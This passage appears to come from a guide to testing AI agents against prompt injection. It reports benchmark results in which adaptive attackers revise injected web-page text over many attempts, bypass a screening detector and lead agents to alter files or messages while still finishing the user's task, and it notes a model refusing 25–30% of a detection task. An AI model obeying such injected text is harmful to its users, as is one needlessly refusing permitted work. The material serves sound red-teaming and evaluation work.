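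Refusals and unreadable answers need a scoring rule before the test starts, because the choice of rule can greatly change the result. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5.1 whether web pages contained injected text, it refused to answer for 25–30% of the pages. Its false alarm rate on clean HTML pages was 6.5% with refusals excluded and 23.6% with refusals counted as alarms.

### Attackers who revise their attempts

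That result comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark with 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites.

The researchers used 1,024 tasks to test how seven agents handle attackers that can adapt. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, other models revised the injection's wording, formatting or placement based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total.

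| Agent | Success with the original injection | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The fixed test ranked the models incorrectly and gave rates that were far too low. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 on the original injections but was about twice as vulnerable to revised ones. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest rates on the fixed test and the highest on the adaptive one.

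Making more attempts, even without improving them, could explain part of the increase, but not most of it. If an injection succeeds 4% of the time on average, as it did against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, eight independent attempts with the same text would succeed on at most 28% of tasks. The adaptive attacker had succeeded on 79% after eight attempts.

Fixed tests also make defenses look stronger than they are. A small detector that screened pages for Flash-Lite blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original injections. With the detector in place, an adaptive attacker still succeeded on 60% of tasks within eight attempts and 84% within 64. Because the success rate depends so much on the number of attempts, testers should report it for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 8 and 64.

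Completing the user's task is not evidence that the agent behaved safely either. The agent protected by the detector also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or other data, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

The attacker could change both wording and position, so these results don't show how much position contributed. A tester can isolate the effect of position by letting the attacker change nothing else. The attacker's success rate is then 100% minus the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely at all five positions above, or 38% for Model A and 18% for Model B. This needs no extra runs, but it is a minimum estimate of the risk because real attackers can also change their wording.

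### Choosing filler and paying for long runs

Encyclopedia articles make good filler for isolating a cause, because a tester can screen them for harmful content and cut them to any length, but they differ from most of what an agent reads at work. Real web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as "click here to continue," which can confuse a model or a detector. On BrowseSafe++, even GPT-6 Astra flagged 14–15% of clean pages as attacks. A sensible compromise is to run the full grid with controlled filler, then repeat a few positions with real documents in the product's format.

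Real data can also show which positions should get the most weight in an average. Among the BrowseSafe++ injections, 11,105 were inside ordinary paragraphs and only 41 were in the tail of a long document. But a classifier and a list of typical phrases selected the pages, so the data may underrepresent injections that a classifier tends to miss, perhaps including those deep in long documents.

Testing one behavior with 100 items and their 100 twins, at five positions and three lengths, takes 84 million input tokens. The longest runs, at 64,000 tokens each, account for about three-quarters of that. Adding a length of 256,000 tokens would raise the total to 340 million, and using an adaptive attacker could multiply the total by up to 64.

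Testers can save money by running every position at the shorter lengths and only the start, middle and end at the longest. Many providers charge less for prompt openings they have recently processed, so using one document for many items can also save money. But items that share a document are not independent, and a quirk of that document could look like an effect of position. It is safer to use several documents, assign items to them at random and keep each item's document the same at every position.
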